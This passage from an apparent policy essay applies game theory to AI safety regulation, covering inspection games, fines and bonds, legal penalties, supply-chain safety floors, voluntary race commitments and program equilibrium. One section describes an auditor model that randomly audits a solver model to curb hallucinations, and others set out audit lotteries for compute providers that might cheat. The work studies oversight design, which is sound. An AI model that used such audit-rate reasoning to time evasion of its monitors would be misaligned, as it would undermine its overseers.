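| Deployer keeps the constraint | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Deployer removes it | −8, −11 | 2, −20 |

No cell in this table is stable. If the verifier expects the deployer to keep the constraint, it skips inspection to save the cost. The deployer then does better by removing the constraint, which makes inspection worthwhile again, and inspection gives the deployer a reason to keep the constraint. The only equilibrium is mixed: each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

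If the deployer removes the constraint with probability $\rho$, an inspection brings the verifier $\rho d v$ on average and costs $c$. The verifier is indifferent when the two are equal:

$$\rho = \frac{c}{dv} = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 20} = 0.1$$

The deployer is indifferent when the verifier inspects at the threshold rate:

$$q = \frac{g}{d\,(g+F)} = \frac{2}{0.5 \times 20} = 0.2$$

The fine appears only in the second equation. If a legislature raises it from 18 to 38, the inspection rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the deployer still removes the constraint 10% of the time. A higher fine would deter the deployer if inspections stayed as frequent. But if the deployer is deterred, the verifier has no removals to find, so it inspects less until removal is just worth the risk again. The verifier then catches 5% of removals instead of 10%. Its average loss stays at 2 because the added losses from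 missed removals offset what it saves on inspections.

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about crime, concluding from a game between criminals and police that, under a wide variety of conditions, harsher penalties have no effect on criminal behaviour at equilibrium. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), he reached the same result in two more models, one of which gives both sides incomplete information. He also compared them with other models that lead to different conclusions, so the result depends on the game's setup.

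Agarwal and colleagues found the same structure in the training of language models. In their game, a "solver" model answers questions and an "auditor" model decides whether to send an answer for closer review. The solver's equilibrium rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs, while the audit rate depends only on what the solver gains from misbehaving and loses when caught. Because this equilibrium is generally unstable, they added a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards as their behaviour changes. In a test on programming problems with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this cut hallucinations by up to 52%. A regulator can't revise its fines that quickly, so the experiment is better evidence of the problem than of a solution governments could copy.

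There are at least three situations in which a higher fine does reduce removals, even in this simple game:

- The fine was too low to deter anyone. With $d=0.5$ and a fine below 2, the deployer removes the constraint every time, even though the verifier always inspects. Raising the fine to 18 cuts the removal rate from 100% to 10%.
- The verifier has a small staff. If it can inspect at most 10% of deployments, a fine of 18 leaves removal profitable however hard the staff work. A fine a little above 38 would bring the threshold within their reach.
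- The verifier keeps part of the fine, so $v$ rises with $F$. If it receives half, a fine of 18 raises $v$ to 29 and lowers the removal rate to about 6.9%, while a fine of 38 lowers it to about 5.1%.

Improving detection from $d = 0.5$ to $d = 0.8$ lowers the removal rate to 6.25% and reduces the number of inspections the verifier needs.

Sharing fines with the verifier rewards false accusations as well as real discoveries. The payoffs here leave out the separate problem of how thoroughly a verifier will look and how honestly it will report.

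### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

The verifier does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate. If it announces that it will inspect slightly more than 20% of deployments, whatever it expects to find, and the deployer believes it, removing the constraint loses money on average, so the deployer keeps it. The verifier spends about 0.2 on inspections and suffers no removals, compared with an average loss of 2 in the mixed equilibrium. Commitment also makes fines useful again. With a fine of 38, the verifier can announce a rate of just over 10% and halve its inspection costs.

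*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) analyses a game in which one player has promised to perform a duty and the other, the inspector, may occasionally check. The inspector can announce its random strategy in advance. The other player can't do the same, because it has already given its promise and can hardly threaten to break it. A deployer that has promised to keep a safety constraint is in the same position.

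*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends Maschler's analysis to an inspector with a limited number of inspections and an inspected party that may want to break the rules several times. The inspector commits to the same inspection probabilities it would use without commitment. The inspected party then obeys the rules while any inspections remain and violates them freely once they run out.

For example, suppose the verifier can inspect only once in two years, the deployer can remove the constraint only once, and the payoffs are the same as before. If the first year passes without an inspection, the verifier will certainly inspect in the second, so the deployer will keep the constraint then. If the verifier inspects in the first year, the deployer can safely remove the constraint in the second and gain 2. Let $q_1$ be the chance of an inspection in the first year. The deployer's expected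 payoff is $2q_1$ from waiting and $-8q_1 + 2(1-q_1)$ from removing the constraint at once. The two are equal at $q_1 = 1/6$. A verifier that commits to slightly more than this gets compliance in the first year, but there is about a one in six chance that it will have no inspection left for the second. A regulator with an annual inspection budget could face the same problem near the end of each year if deployers can count its inspections.

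Commitment creates a time-inconsistency problem for the verifier. Once the announcement has worked, each inspection costs money and finds nothing, so the verifier is tempted to skip it. A deployer that suspects this will go back to removing the constraint some of the time. Outsiders must therefore be able to check the announcement. *Recursive Inspection Games* describes a hypothetical "roulette wheel" that decides, with a verifiable probability, whether an inspection takes place.

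A recent proposal for a market in AI computation contains a working design for such a wheel. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, want owners of idle graphics cards to run AI models for strangers. An owner could cheat by running a smaller model than the customer paid for, and checking an answer costs about as much as producing it. The protocol therefore audits only a few jobs, and picks them by public lottery:

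1. Before the job starts, the parties sign an agreement that names a future round of public random numbers.
2. The owner delivers the answer, and a signed receipt for the job goes into a public log.
3. Only then does the random number for that round appear. A fixed formula combines it with the receipt to give a number between 0 and 1.
4. If that number is below the published audit rate, an auditor reruns the job.

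The owner can't know at delivery whether an audit will follow. Anyone can repeat the lottery calculation afterwards, so whoever runs the market can't quietly audit less than it promised or single out particular owners. A regulator could choose which AI deployers to inspect in the same way, although the lottery would only prove that an inspection was due, not that the inspector did it properly.

Committing to an inspection rate may not always be the better choice. In *Commitment versus Flexibility*, Leshem and Tabbach compare an enforcer that commits to a level of enforcement with one that lets the offender move first and then adjusts to the actual level of non-compliance. They show that the better choice depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Flexibility is probably more valuable when the verifier can observe roughly how much cheating occurs. When removals are hard to see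 without an inspection, the verifier has little to adjust to, and the case for announcing an inspection rate is stronger.

### Fines that a deployer cannot pay

A fine deters only up to the amount the deployer can lose. If a court imposes a fine of 18 on a firm with assets of 4, the firm goes bankrupt and pays 4. With $g=2$ and $d=0.5$, the verifier would then have to inspect 67% of deployments instead of 20%. This limited liability matters most for start-ups and for harms so large that no company could pay for them.

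One answer is a bond, money the deployer hands over in advance and forfeits if the verifier catches a violation. A bond doesn't depend on the deployer's solvency at the time of the violation, but it ties up capital. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, put the cost of locked capital at roughly 4.7% to 7.4% a year, a figure from cryptocurrency markets. At those rates, a bond of 18 would cost the deployer in the approval game about 0.8 to 1.3 a year. If the payoffs in that game are also yearly, the deployer should be willing to post the bond, because a credible promise is worth 3 to it.

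Lin and Zhang propose a cheaper form of security for their market, in which the deployer's own unpaid earnings serve as the bond. Customers' payments wait for several days before they reach the owner of the graphics card, who loses all of them if an audit reveals cheating. In the notation used here, with a bond $B$ and unpaid earnings $E$, honesty is the best choice when

$$qd\,(B+E) \ge g$$

The left-hand side has no separate $g$ because Lin and Zhang conservatively assume that a cheater keeps its gain even after discovery. A busy owner has more unpaid earnings at stake, so the auditor can check a smaller share of its jobs. With a seven-day delay, a 90% detection probability and a safety factor of two, about 0.32 audits per owner per day are enough, whether the owner handles 200 jobs a day or 20,000. A newcomer with no earnings needs a bond of about a ninth of the payment for one job, if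 an auditor always checks the first job and checks many of the next few.

These results come from a simplified model, and Lin works for a Beijing AI company. The idea could still apply to safety constraints. A hospital that buys an AI system could pay a year in arrears and withhold the money if inspectors find that the supplier has switched off a safeguard. This would work less well for a developer that earns nothing yet from the system, for example during training.

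Several existing services for AI computation require providers to post a bond, or stake, and take part of it when a check reveals cheating. *EigenAI* (2026) describes one such service, which has a committee rerun a disputed computation and, if the results differ, divides part of the provider's stake among the challengers and verifiers. The paper claims that cheating has negative expected value at any reasonable rate of challenges.

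Shang and colleagues dispute this kind of claim. They start from the usual test for a single round, with a perfect audit at rate $q$ that costs a caught provider a share $a$ of its stake $K$:

$$q\,a\,K \ge g$$

A provider that loses only part of its stake can carry on cheating with less left to lose, while each round of cheating still saves it as much as before. If $\delta$ is again the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, the provider resists the temptation to cheat in every round only when

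$$q\,a\,K \ge g\left(1 + \frac{\delta q a}{1-\delta}\right)$$

With 1% audits and a loss of one fifth of the stake, the stake must be about 4% larger than the one-round test requires at $\delta = 0.95$, and about 20% larger at $\delta = 0.99$. Patience therefore makes cheating harder to deter, the opposite of its effect on reputation, because the relationship continues after cheating is discovered. A patient provider gives more weight to the later rounds, when it can still cheat but has less stake left to lose.

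Shang and colleagues estimate that cheating would raise profits by 1.5% to 8% in three existing services, including EigenAI. That seems too high, because the estimate assumes a stake that barely passes the one-round test, while they also report stakes of 1,000 to 10,000 times the payment for a query. By their own formula, a provider that always cheats loses money at stakes that large. The warning about partial penalties is sound, but it applies to promises backed by small stakes.

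The gap disappears if a caught provider loses its whole stake and has to leave. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, every cheating strategy then earned 84% to 87% less than honesty. They also recommend keeping the stake at risk for some time after a provider asks to withdraw it (200 days in their example), so that nobody can cheat and then leave with the money. Finally, they propose auditing more often after suspicious signs, which in one calculation reduced the audit rate needed for a provider with a clean record from 37% to 14.5%.

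### Penalties for deployers that did nothing wrong

Existing services avoid taking a provider's whole stake because audits are sometimes wrong. Two honest runs of the same model on different hardware can give different answers, so an honest provider could lose its whole stake if that were the penalty.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. Let $f$ be the chance that an inspection wrongly reports a removal. A deployer that keeps the constraint now expects to lose $qfF$, so compliance is worth less than before, and the condition for a binding constraint becomes

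$$q\,\big[d\,(g+F) - fF\big] \ge g$$

With $F=18$ and $d=0.5$, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the share of deployments the verifier has to inspect from 20% to about 24%. If the verifier accused innocent and guilty deployers equally often, no fine could deter anyone.

A larger penalty doesn't solve this problem, as Lin and Zhang show for their market. A bigger stake allows fewer audits, but each false alarm then costs an honest owner more, and the two effects cancel out. The scheme's viability depends on $f/d$, the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the detection rate. If honest owners will tolerate losing at most 1% of their income to false alarms, cheating saves as much as the full price of the job, and an audit catches a cheater 90% of the time, then the false-alarm rate has to be 0.9% or lower. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, no audit rate would both deter cheaters and keep honest owners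 in the market.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspectors that announce their procedures and sometimes raise false alarms. It finds that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party still complies, so some error is tolerable. An appeals process would reduce wrongful penalties, but it would also give a guilty deployer more time.

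### What current laws threaten

The European Union's AI Act has the larger of the two maximum penalties considered here. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the text of the article on ai-act-law.eu, also allows fines for supplying misleading information and for refusing the Commission access to a model. These fines matter because a deployer that could turn inspectors away without being fined would reduce $q$ to zero.

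The penalties in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, are much smaller. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), they depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized for failing to report a safety incident, for example, or for not complying with its own published safety framework. A California Legislature analysis shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Yet the law concerns catastrophic risks, defined in the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

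Applying the inequality to these penalties requires a value for the gain from removal. No public figure exists for any particular developer, so the table uses illustrative gains for a hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion, for which the European maximum fine is $300 million. It shows how likely discovery must be before the maximum fine for a single violation makes the constraint binding. A fine doesn't by itself take back profits already made, so the table also covers a developer that keeps its gain after discovery, for which the condition is $qdF \ge g$.

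| Illustrative gain from removal | EU maximum, developer loses the gain | EU maximum, developer keeps the gain | SB 53 maximum, developer loses the gain | SB 53 maximum, developer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3% | 3% | 91% | Cannot deter |
| $100 million | 25% | 33% | 99% | Cannot deter |
| $1 billion | 77% | Cannot deter | 99.9% | Cannot deter |

The European maximum fine could deter a developer from removing a constraint if the removal were worth 1% of turnover and the Commission had a fairly good chance of discovering it. The fine would be much less likely to deter a removal worth 10%. Shang and colleagues estimate that a provider saves 15% to 40% of its price by secretly substituting a cheaper model. If removing a constraint saved a developer the same share of its whole turnover, the Commission would need an 83% to 93% chance of discovering the removal to deter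 it, even if the developer had to give up the savings as well as pay the fine. Most safety constraints probably cost less than that, but one that delays a release in a close race might cost more.

SB 53's fine adds almost nothing to the penalty of losing the gain from removing a safeguard, unless courts count many separate violations. If they counted each of 100 days without the safeguard as a violation, the maximum fine would rise to $100 million, and a 50% chance of discovery would deter a removal worth that much. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have set penalties of up to 10% of the developer's computing costs for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. On a hypothetical $1 billion training run, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million.

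New York's RAISE Act also regulates frontier developers, and the same test applies to it. If a developer would gain $100 million but lose that gain on discovery, a $10 million penalty would require a 91% chance of discovery to deter the developer, and a $100 million penalty would require a 50% chance.

All these figures are legal maximums, and a regulator may impose less. But $F$ also includes lost customers, lost approvals and civil claims. A $1 million penalty with a public finding of wrongdoing could therefore cost a developer far more than $1 million if its customers care about the finding.

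The fines also apply only to legally binding commitments. The European penalty covers duties under the AI Act, so a developer that drops a stricter voluntary safeguard may owe nothing. SB 53 goes further in one respect by making a developer's own framework enforceable. But the developer writes that framework, and if it expects a commitment to become expensive, it has a reason to keep the wording vague or to amend the text before removing the safeguard.

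## The case that developers gain from rules that bind them

On this view, regulation can be a commitment device that developers would choose for themselves, even though it exposes them to fines. The deployer in the approval game would give up as much as 3 to make its promise credible, and a legal penalty of more than 2 for breaking the promise would be enough to do that. Regulation may be worth even more to developers when it also binds the firms they work with or compete against, since a firm's own promise cannot bind other firms.

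### A generalist and a specialist

Two firms develop many AI products. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this process as a game. A regulator first sets minimum safety levels, or floors, for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue, the generalist invests in the model's safety and performance, and the specialist adds to both. Costs are quadratic, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing.

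A version with safety alone is enough to show the mechanism. The generalist adds $x$ units of safety and the specialist adds $y$. Customers pay $r$ for each unit in the finished product, and the generalist keeps a share $h$ of the revenue. The payoffs are

$$U_G = h\,r(x+y) - c_0x^2, \qquad U_D = (1-h)\,r(x+y) - c_1y^2$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the costs. Without a rule, each firm adds safety until the last unit costs as much as it brings that firm:

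$$x = \frac{h\,r}{2c_0}, \qquad y = \frac{(1-h)\,r}{2c_1}$$

Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are all 1 and the firms share revenue equally. Each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each earns 3/16, or about 0.188. If each added 0.5 instead, safety would be 1 and each would earn 0.25, which maximizes their combined earnings. They invest too little because each ignores the half of the revenue from its investment that goes to the other.

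Suppose the generalist and the specialist agree to add 0.5 each, and the generalist does so. The specialist, which moves last, earns 0.25 if it keeps the agreement. But if it adds only 0.25, it saves more in costs than it loses in revenue, and earns 0.313. The generalist then earns 0.125, less than it would have earned with no agreement. The generalist can foresee this, so it doesn't make the extra investment. The specialist is in the same position as a deployer that has already won approval.

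A rule can remove the specialist's last-minute option. The table shows how different safety floors work when the firms keep splitting revenue equally. A floor on the specialist applies to the safety of the finished product, including whatever the generalist has built in.

| Rule | Safety added by the generalist | Safety of the product | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
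| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 for the generalist only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |

When safety floors bind both firms, safety doubles and each firm earns a third more. Together they would pay up to 0.125 for such a rule. A floor on the generalist alone still lets the specialist shirk. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone also produces a safe product, but the generalist does just enough to keep the specialist from leaving the deal and takes all the profit.

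Laufer and colleagues prove that slightly higher floors on both firms leave both better off under any split that gives each some revenue, so the gain from two floors does not depend on these particular numbers. Each firm had already invested up to the point where a little more safety would cost about as much as it would earn, so a small compulsory increase by itself barely reduces the firm's profit. The firm also receives a share of the revenue from the other firm's increase.

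This argument holds only if customers pay for safety. If $r$ were zero, neither firm would invest in safety, and any floor would only cost them money. The model therefore applies better to reliable software for a hospital than to a refusal rule that customers would rather do without. A developer would need some other reason to welcome a rule of that kind, such as a licence it could not otherwise get.

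### Why a weak floor can lower safety

The last row of the table shows what Laufer and colleagues call backfiring. Although the floor of 0.49 is below the 0.5 that the firms would have reached without a rule, it requires the specialist to bring the product up to 0.49 however little the generalist invests. The generalist can therefore invest nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. Without the rule, investing nothing would have been a bad idea for the generalist, because the specialist would have added only 0.25.

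In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. If the floor is below 0.375, the generalist prefers to invest as before, because the product would otherwise earn too little. Laufer and colleagues prove that some range of floors reduces safety for every revenue split that gives both firms a share, and find that this range is wider when the generalist's share is larger.

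They also let the firms renegotiate the revenue split after the regulator announces the floor. If the firms choose the split that maximises their total payoff, the generalist takes about 88% of the revenue and earns 0.37, while the specialist earns nothing. If they instead bargain to equal payoffs, each earns about 0.125, and even the generalist is worse off than without the rule. Safety falls to 0.49 in both cases. Whether the generalist benefits from a weak rule therefore depends on its bargaining power.

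Adding performance back into the model did not remove either effect. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 games with different floors and revenue splits, and found that floors backfired when they applied mainly to the specialist and were set just below the safety level the firms would have chosen. When a floor helped both firms, it burdened them roughly equally. All the games use the same simple set of costs, so even this many give little evidence of how common backfiring would be in real markets.

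Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring in a model where one provider serves several competing specialists, accidents cost the specialists money, and safety investments make accidents rarer. A floor below the level the specialists would choose anyway has no effect, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to competition and bargaining, which Laufer and colleagues treat more simply. The order of moves probably matters too. Tsoy's provider invests before negotiating its fee, so it can charge for the safety work it spares its customers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms fix the split before the generalist invests, so the generalist gains from leaving the work to someone else.

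Regulation can still be a commitment device in Tsoy's model. The specialists may collectively be willing to pay the provider for a safer model, but each negotiates separately, so the provider doesn't receive the full value of its investment in safety and may invest too little. A moderate minimum safety standard for the provider can then raise the industry's total profit, but a strict one lowers that profit and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes.

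*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar argument about compulsory insurance against catastrophes. As in the racing models, each developer bears only part of the damage it risks, but if the law required frontier developers to insure themselves, the insurer could police them all. This might raise the developers' profits as well as public welfare, because it could prevent an accident that destroyed public trust in AI, as the Three Mile Island accident destroyed trust in nuclear power.

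### A race in which firms can promise to be safe

A regulator that sets a minimum safety standard has to know roughly how much safety is worth having. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme in which the regulator needs to know less. Competing firms may sign a binding agreement to act safely, and only those that sign and then break it face punishment.

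They study the scheme with evolutionary game theory, which follows a population of players who tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most, and occasionally try another at random, without having to calculate the best move in advance. The measure of a strategy's success is how much of the time the population spends using it.

In each race two firms compete for a prize $B$, which takes $W$ rounds of safe development to reach. Each round also brings market revenue $b$, which they share in proportion to their speed. A safe firm pays a cost $c$ per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm pays nothing extra and moves at speed $s$, which is greater than 1, but with probability $p_r$ it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Averaged over the rounds of the race, a firm's payoffs are

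$$\begin{aligned}
\text{both safe:}\quad & \frac{B}{2W} + \frac{b}{2} - c\\
\text{safe, rival unsafe:}\quad & \frac{b}{s+1} - c\\
\text{unsafe, rival safe:}\quad & (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sb}{s+1}\right)\\
\text{both unsafe:}\quad & (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + \frac{b}{2}\right)
\end{aligned}$$

Han and colleagues use $B = 10{,}000$, $W = 100$, $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$, which gives these payoffs per round:

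| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

When the risk of disaster, $p_r$, is 0.6, each firm does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer to be safe together. At 0.9, firms develop safely without any outside help. At 0.2, two unsafe firms earn more than two safe ones, because they finish sooner and disasters are fairly rare. When the prize is large, two unsafe firms earn more whenever $p_r$ is below $1 - 1/s$, here about 0.33, and individual and joint interests conflict from there up to $1 - 1/(3s)$, about 0.78.

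Punishing every unsafe firm can reduce welfare when the risk is below 0.33, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. In their model, a firm that punishes an unsafe rival slows both the rival and itself. If it gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from the rival, the rival drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and falls behind. Safe development then spreads through much of the low-risk range. At a risk of 0.2, each firm in an all-safe population earns 51 per round instead of 61.6.

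"Welfare" here means only the payoffs of the racing firms, and a disaster harms only the firm that took the risk. If disasters also hurt the public, risk-taking would be desirable over a smaller range or not at all, and punishing it would more often be right. The result is a reasonable warning about rules for low-stakes products, but it has little bearing on technologies whose failures could kill people outside the firm.

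### What the agreement changes

Under the voluntary scheme, an agreement takes effect only if both firms sign. A firm can follow one of five strategies:

- Sign and keep the agreement, but never punish a cheat.
- Sign, keep the agreement and punish a rival that breaks it.
- Sign and then cheat.
- Refuse to sign and develop unsafely.
- Refuse to sign but develop safely anyway.

Firms that sign and keep their word act safely only when their rival has also signed. If the rival refuses, they develop unsafely too, so a firm cannot profit from refusing while its rival develops safely. At a risk of 0.6, two honest signatories earn 51 each, less a small cost for making the agreement, while a firm that refuses earns 30.8 against them. At a risk of 0.2, refusing is more profitable, earning 61.6. Firms therefore have a reason to sign only when joint safety earns them more than joint risk-taking, and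 the regulator does not need to know which earns more.

The simulations follow this pattern. Open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, signatories that punish dominate in the lower part of the range where interests conflict, and firms that are safe without an agreement dominate when the risk is high. Compared with punishing all unsafe firms, the scheme avoids over-regulation at low risk. It also reduces unsafe development at a risk of 0.6 for most punishment strengths. At risks of 0.75 and 0.9, both approaches produce mostly safe development.

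The results are similar when an outside institution punishes firms, which spares the other firms that burden. Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations. Cutting the institution's penalty from 1 to 0.5 reduces over-regulation in the version without agreements, but it makes sanctions less effective where firms' interests conflict, because a cheat that loses 0.5 still moves at speed 1, as fast as an honest firm.

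The firms have to learn how dangerous their technology is, even if the regulator doesn't. In the model, they learn by copying successful firms. That could work for frequent, modest failures, but a firm that takes a small risk of a huge disaster will usually look more successful than its careful rivals until the disaster happens.

An experiment offers some evidence that competitors match each other's behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a shorter race with the same speeds and per-round payoffs. Players were more likely to develop unsafely after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of playing unsafely next by roughly 80%. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant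 difference to how often people played unsafely. The findings about opponents came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed. The players were online volunteers who could not sign an agreement, so the experiment did not test the scheme itself.

### Enforcement

Laufer and colleagues assume that the firms cannot break a floor, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Without such enforcement, the specialist again has an incentive to shirk. In the worked example, it would gain 0.063 by ignoring its floor. If it lost this gain when caught and also paid a fine equal to its honest profit of 0.25, the inspection threshold implies that the chance of discovery would have to be at least 20% to deter it. The model explains why both firms would welcome an inspector with that chance of success, but not how to get one.

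Han and colleagues go further by varying the strength of punishment and allowing firms to cheat. Cheats appear in their results when punishment is inefficient. If a punisher must give up 1 unit of speed to slow a cheat by 1, the punisher stops while the cheat still moves at 0.5. But the model assumes that every firm sees what its rival did in the previous round. A signatory that cheated in secret would keep its full speed and its partner's trust.

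Han and colleagues propose enforcing the agreements through ordinary legal contracts, and mention damage to a cheat's reputation as another possible punishment. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) tests a version of the reputation idea in a similar evolutionary model, with press coverage of misdeeds in place of fines. Coverage can make developers act safely, but not if it is too unreliable, or if safety or access to the media costs too much. In the journal version of their paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han and colleagues accept that their scheme is closer to law than to the usual voluntary code, since firms that choose to join can't then opt out of sanctions.

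How much enforcement a race needs depends on the size of the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models of AI development for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, when firms might also cooperate, for example by testing each other's systems. In Han and colleagues' example, a safe firm facing a safe rival earns 51 per round, 50 of which comes from the prize. Without the prize, at a risk of 0.6, the firm would earn 1 by being safe and 0.96 by being unsafe, so it would have no reason to cheat.

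### Rules that suit the firms that ask for them

Firms can also gain from bad regulation. A generalist with enough bargaining power would favour a weak safety floor for specialists over no rule, even though the floor makes products less safe. It could present this as support for regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology. Laufer and colleagues suggest that their model may help explain why firms publicly call for regulation. The model also implies that such calls are poor evidence that a rule will improve safety. It identifies a motive for self-serving lobbying but does not show that any particular developer has done it.

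Even a rule that helps both firms may be weaker than the public would want. In the worked example, their joint profit is highest at a safety level of 1. If the regulator raises both floors further in the same proportion, their profits fall, and at a safety level of 1.5 they earn no more than they would without a rule. The firms would therefore tolerate floors up to 1.5 but lobby for 1, however much an accident might harm other people. Gan has a similar reservation about the common rule on research speed, which doesn't account for losses to anyone but the labs.

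Laufer and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to put floors on both firms and to avoid setting one just below what the industry already does. A regulator could follow this advice without trusting either firm, although it would have to know what both would do if there were no rule. Han and colleagues' model has no equivalent protection, because it takes the meaning of "safe" as given. Firms that wrote their own agreement could define "safe" as whatever they were already doing.

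The White House accord of September 2026 shows that developers will sign commitments that place little burden on them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia all signed it, but as Gan notes, it sets no penalties.

### Firms outside the rule

A rule that covers only some competitors gives the others an advantage. Laufer and colleagues' model can't capture this, because it has a single supply chain and the regulator can bind every firm in it. If floors made a product more expensive to develop, both firms might lose customers to a rival chain under a laxer government. Tsoy's model doesn't cover this case either, because its competing specialists all face the same floor and buy from the same provider.

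In Han and colleagues' model, a firm may stay outside the agreement, and signatories protect themselves by developing unsafely when they race against it. This removes the outsider's advantage, but at a risk of 0.6 both firms in that race earn 30.8 instead of 51. When only two firms race, the harm is limited to them. In a race among three, two signatories could not be safe towards each other and unsafe towards the third, because each develops only one AI model. A single outsider might then make the agreement worthless to everyone. Han and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold with more firms, but leave agreements among more than two for future work.

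In the experiment, players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development than those who were ahead. A signatory might therefore abandon its promise as soon as a rival outside the agreement took the lead, even if that rival never won.

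## The case for building the constraint into the AI system

A user whose AI system cannot take some profitable action gives up what that action would have earned. But if others can see the constraint, they may cooperate with the user because of it, which can make it an advantage. On this view, the AI system is itself a commitment device. No court has to enforce the commitment, and the other side doesn't have to sign anything, unlike the agreements between racing firms, which took effect only if both firms signed.

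### Programs that read each other's code

The theory predates current AI systems. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined two people who each submit a computer program to act for them. Each program can read the other's code before it chooses an action. In his example, the two people decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both gain if both share, but each does best by refusing while the other shares. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with illustrative payoffs (the row player's first):

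| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who picks an action directly should defect, since defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Suppose instead that both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program faces one that defects, and so gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because defecting is the best response to a program that always defects.

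Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other's code can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to. In the approval game, the approver can hold the deployer to 3 by refusing, and the deployer can hold the approver to 0 by removing the constraint. Approval with the constraint in place gives the deployer 6 and the approver 1, so two such programs could sustain it without fines or inspectors.

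However, comparing texts is a fragile test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program would defect against a copy of itself that differed only in a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does. AI systems from different companies would never match, and a routine update to one of two identical systems would end their cooperation.

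One fix is for a program to cooperate only after proving that the other program will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) constructs such programs. They can cooperate with programs written differently, and they never cooperate with one that defects. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

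They prefer programs that run the other program to see what it does. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes an early version for two players. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates immediately, and every program further up the chain copies it. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each decision takes 20 program runs on average. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.2, so its owner would do better to cooperate and get 3.

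With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and for small $\varepsilon$ the simulations would multiply faster than they ended. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this with a list of random numbers that determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game a program looks back on. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so they start from an earlier round and the process has to stop. The simulated programs can't detect that they are being simulated. If all the programs share one random list, they can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than its threat point. Without a shared list, simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

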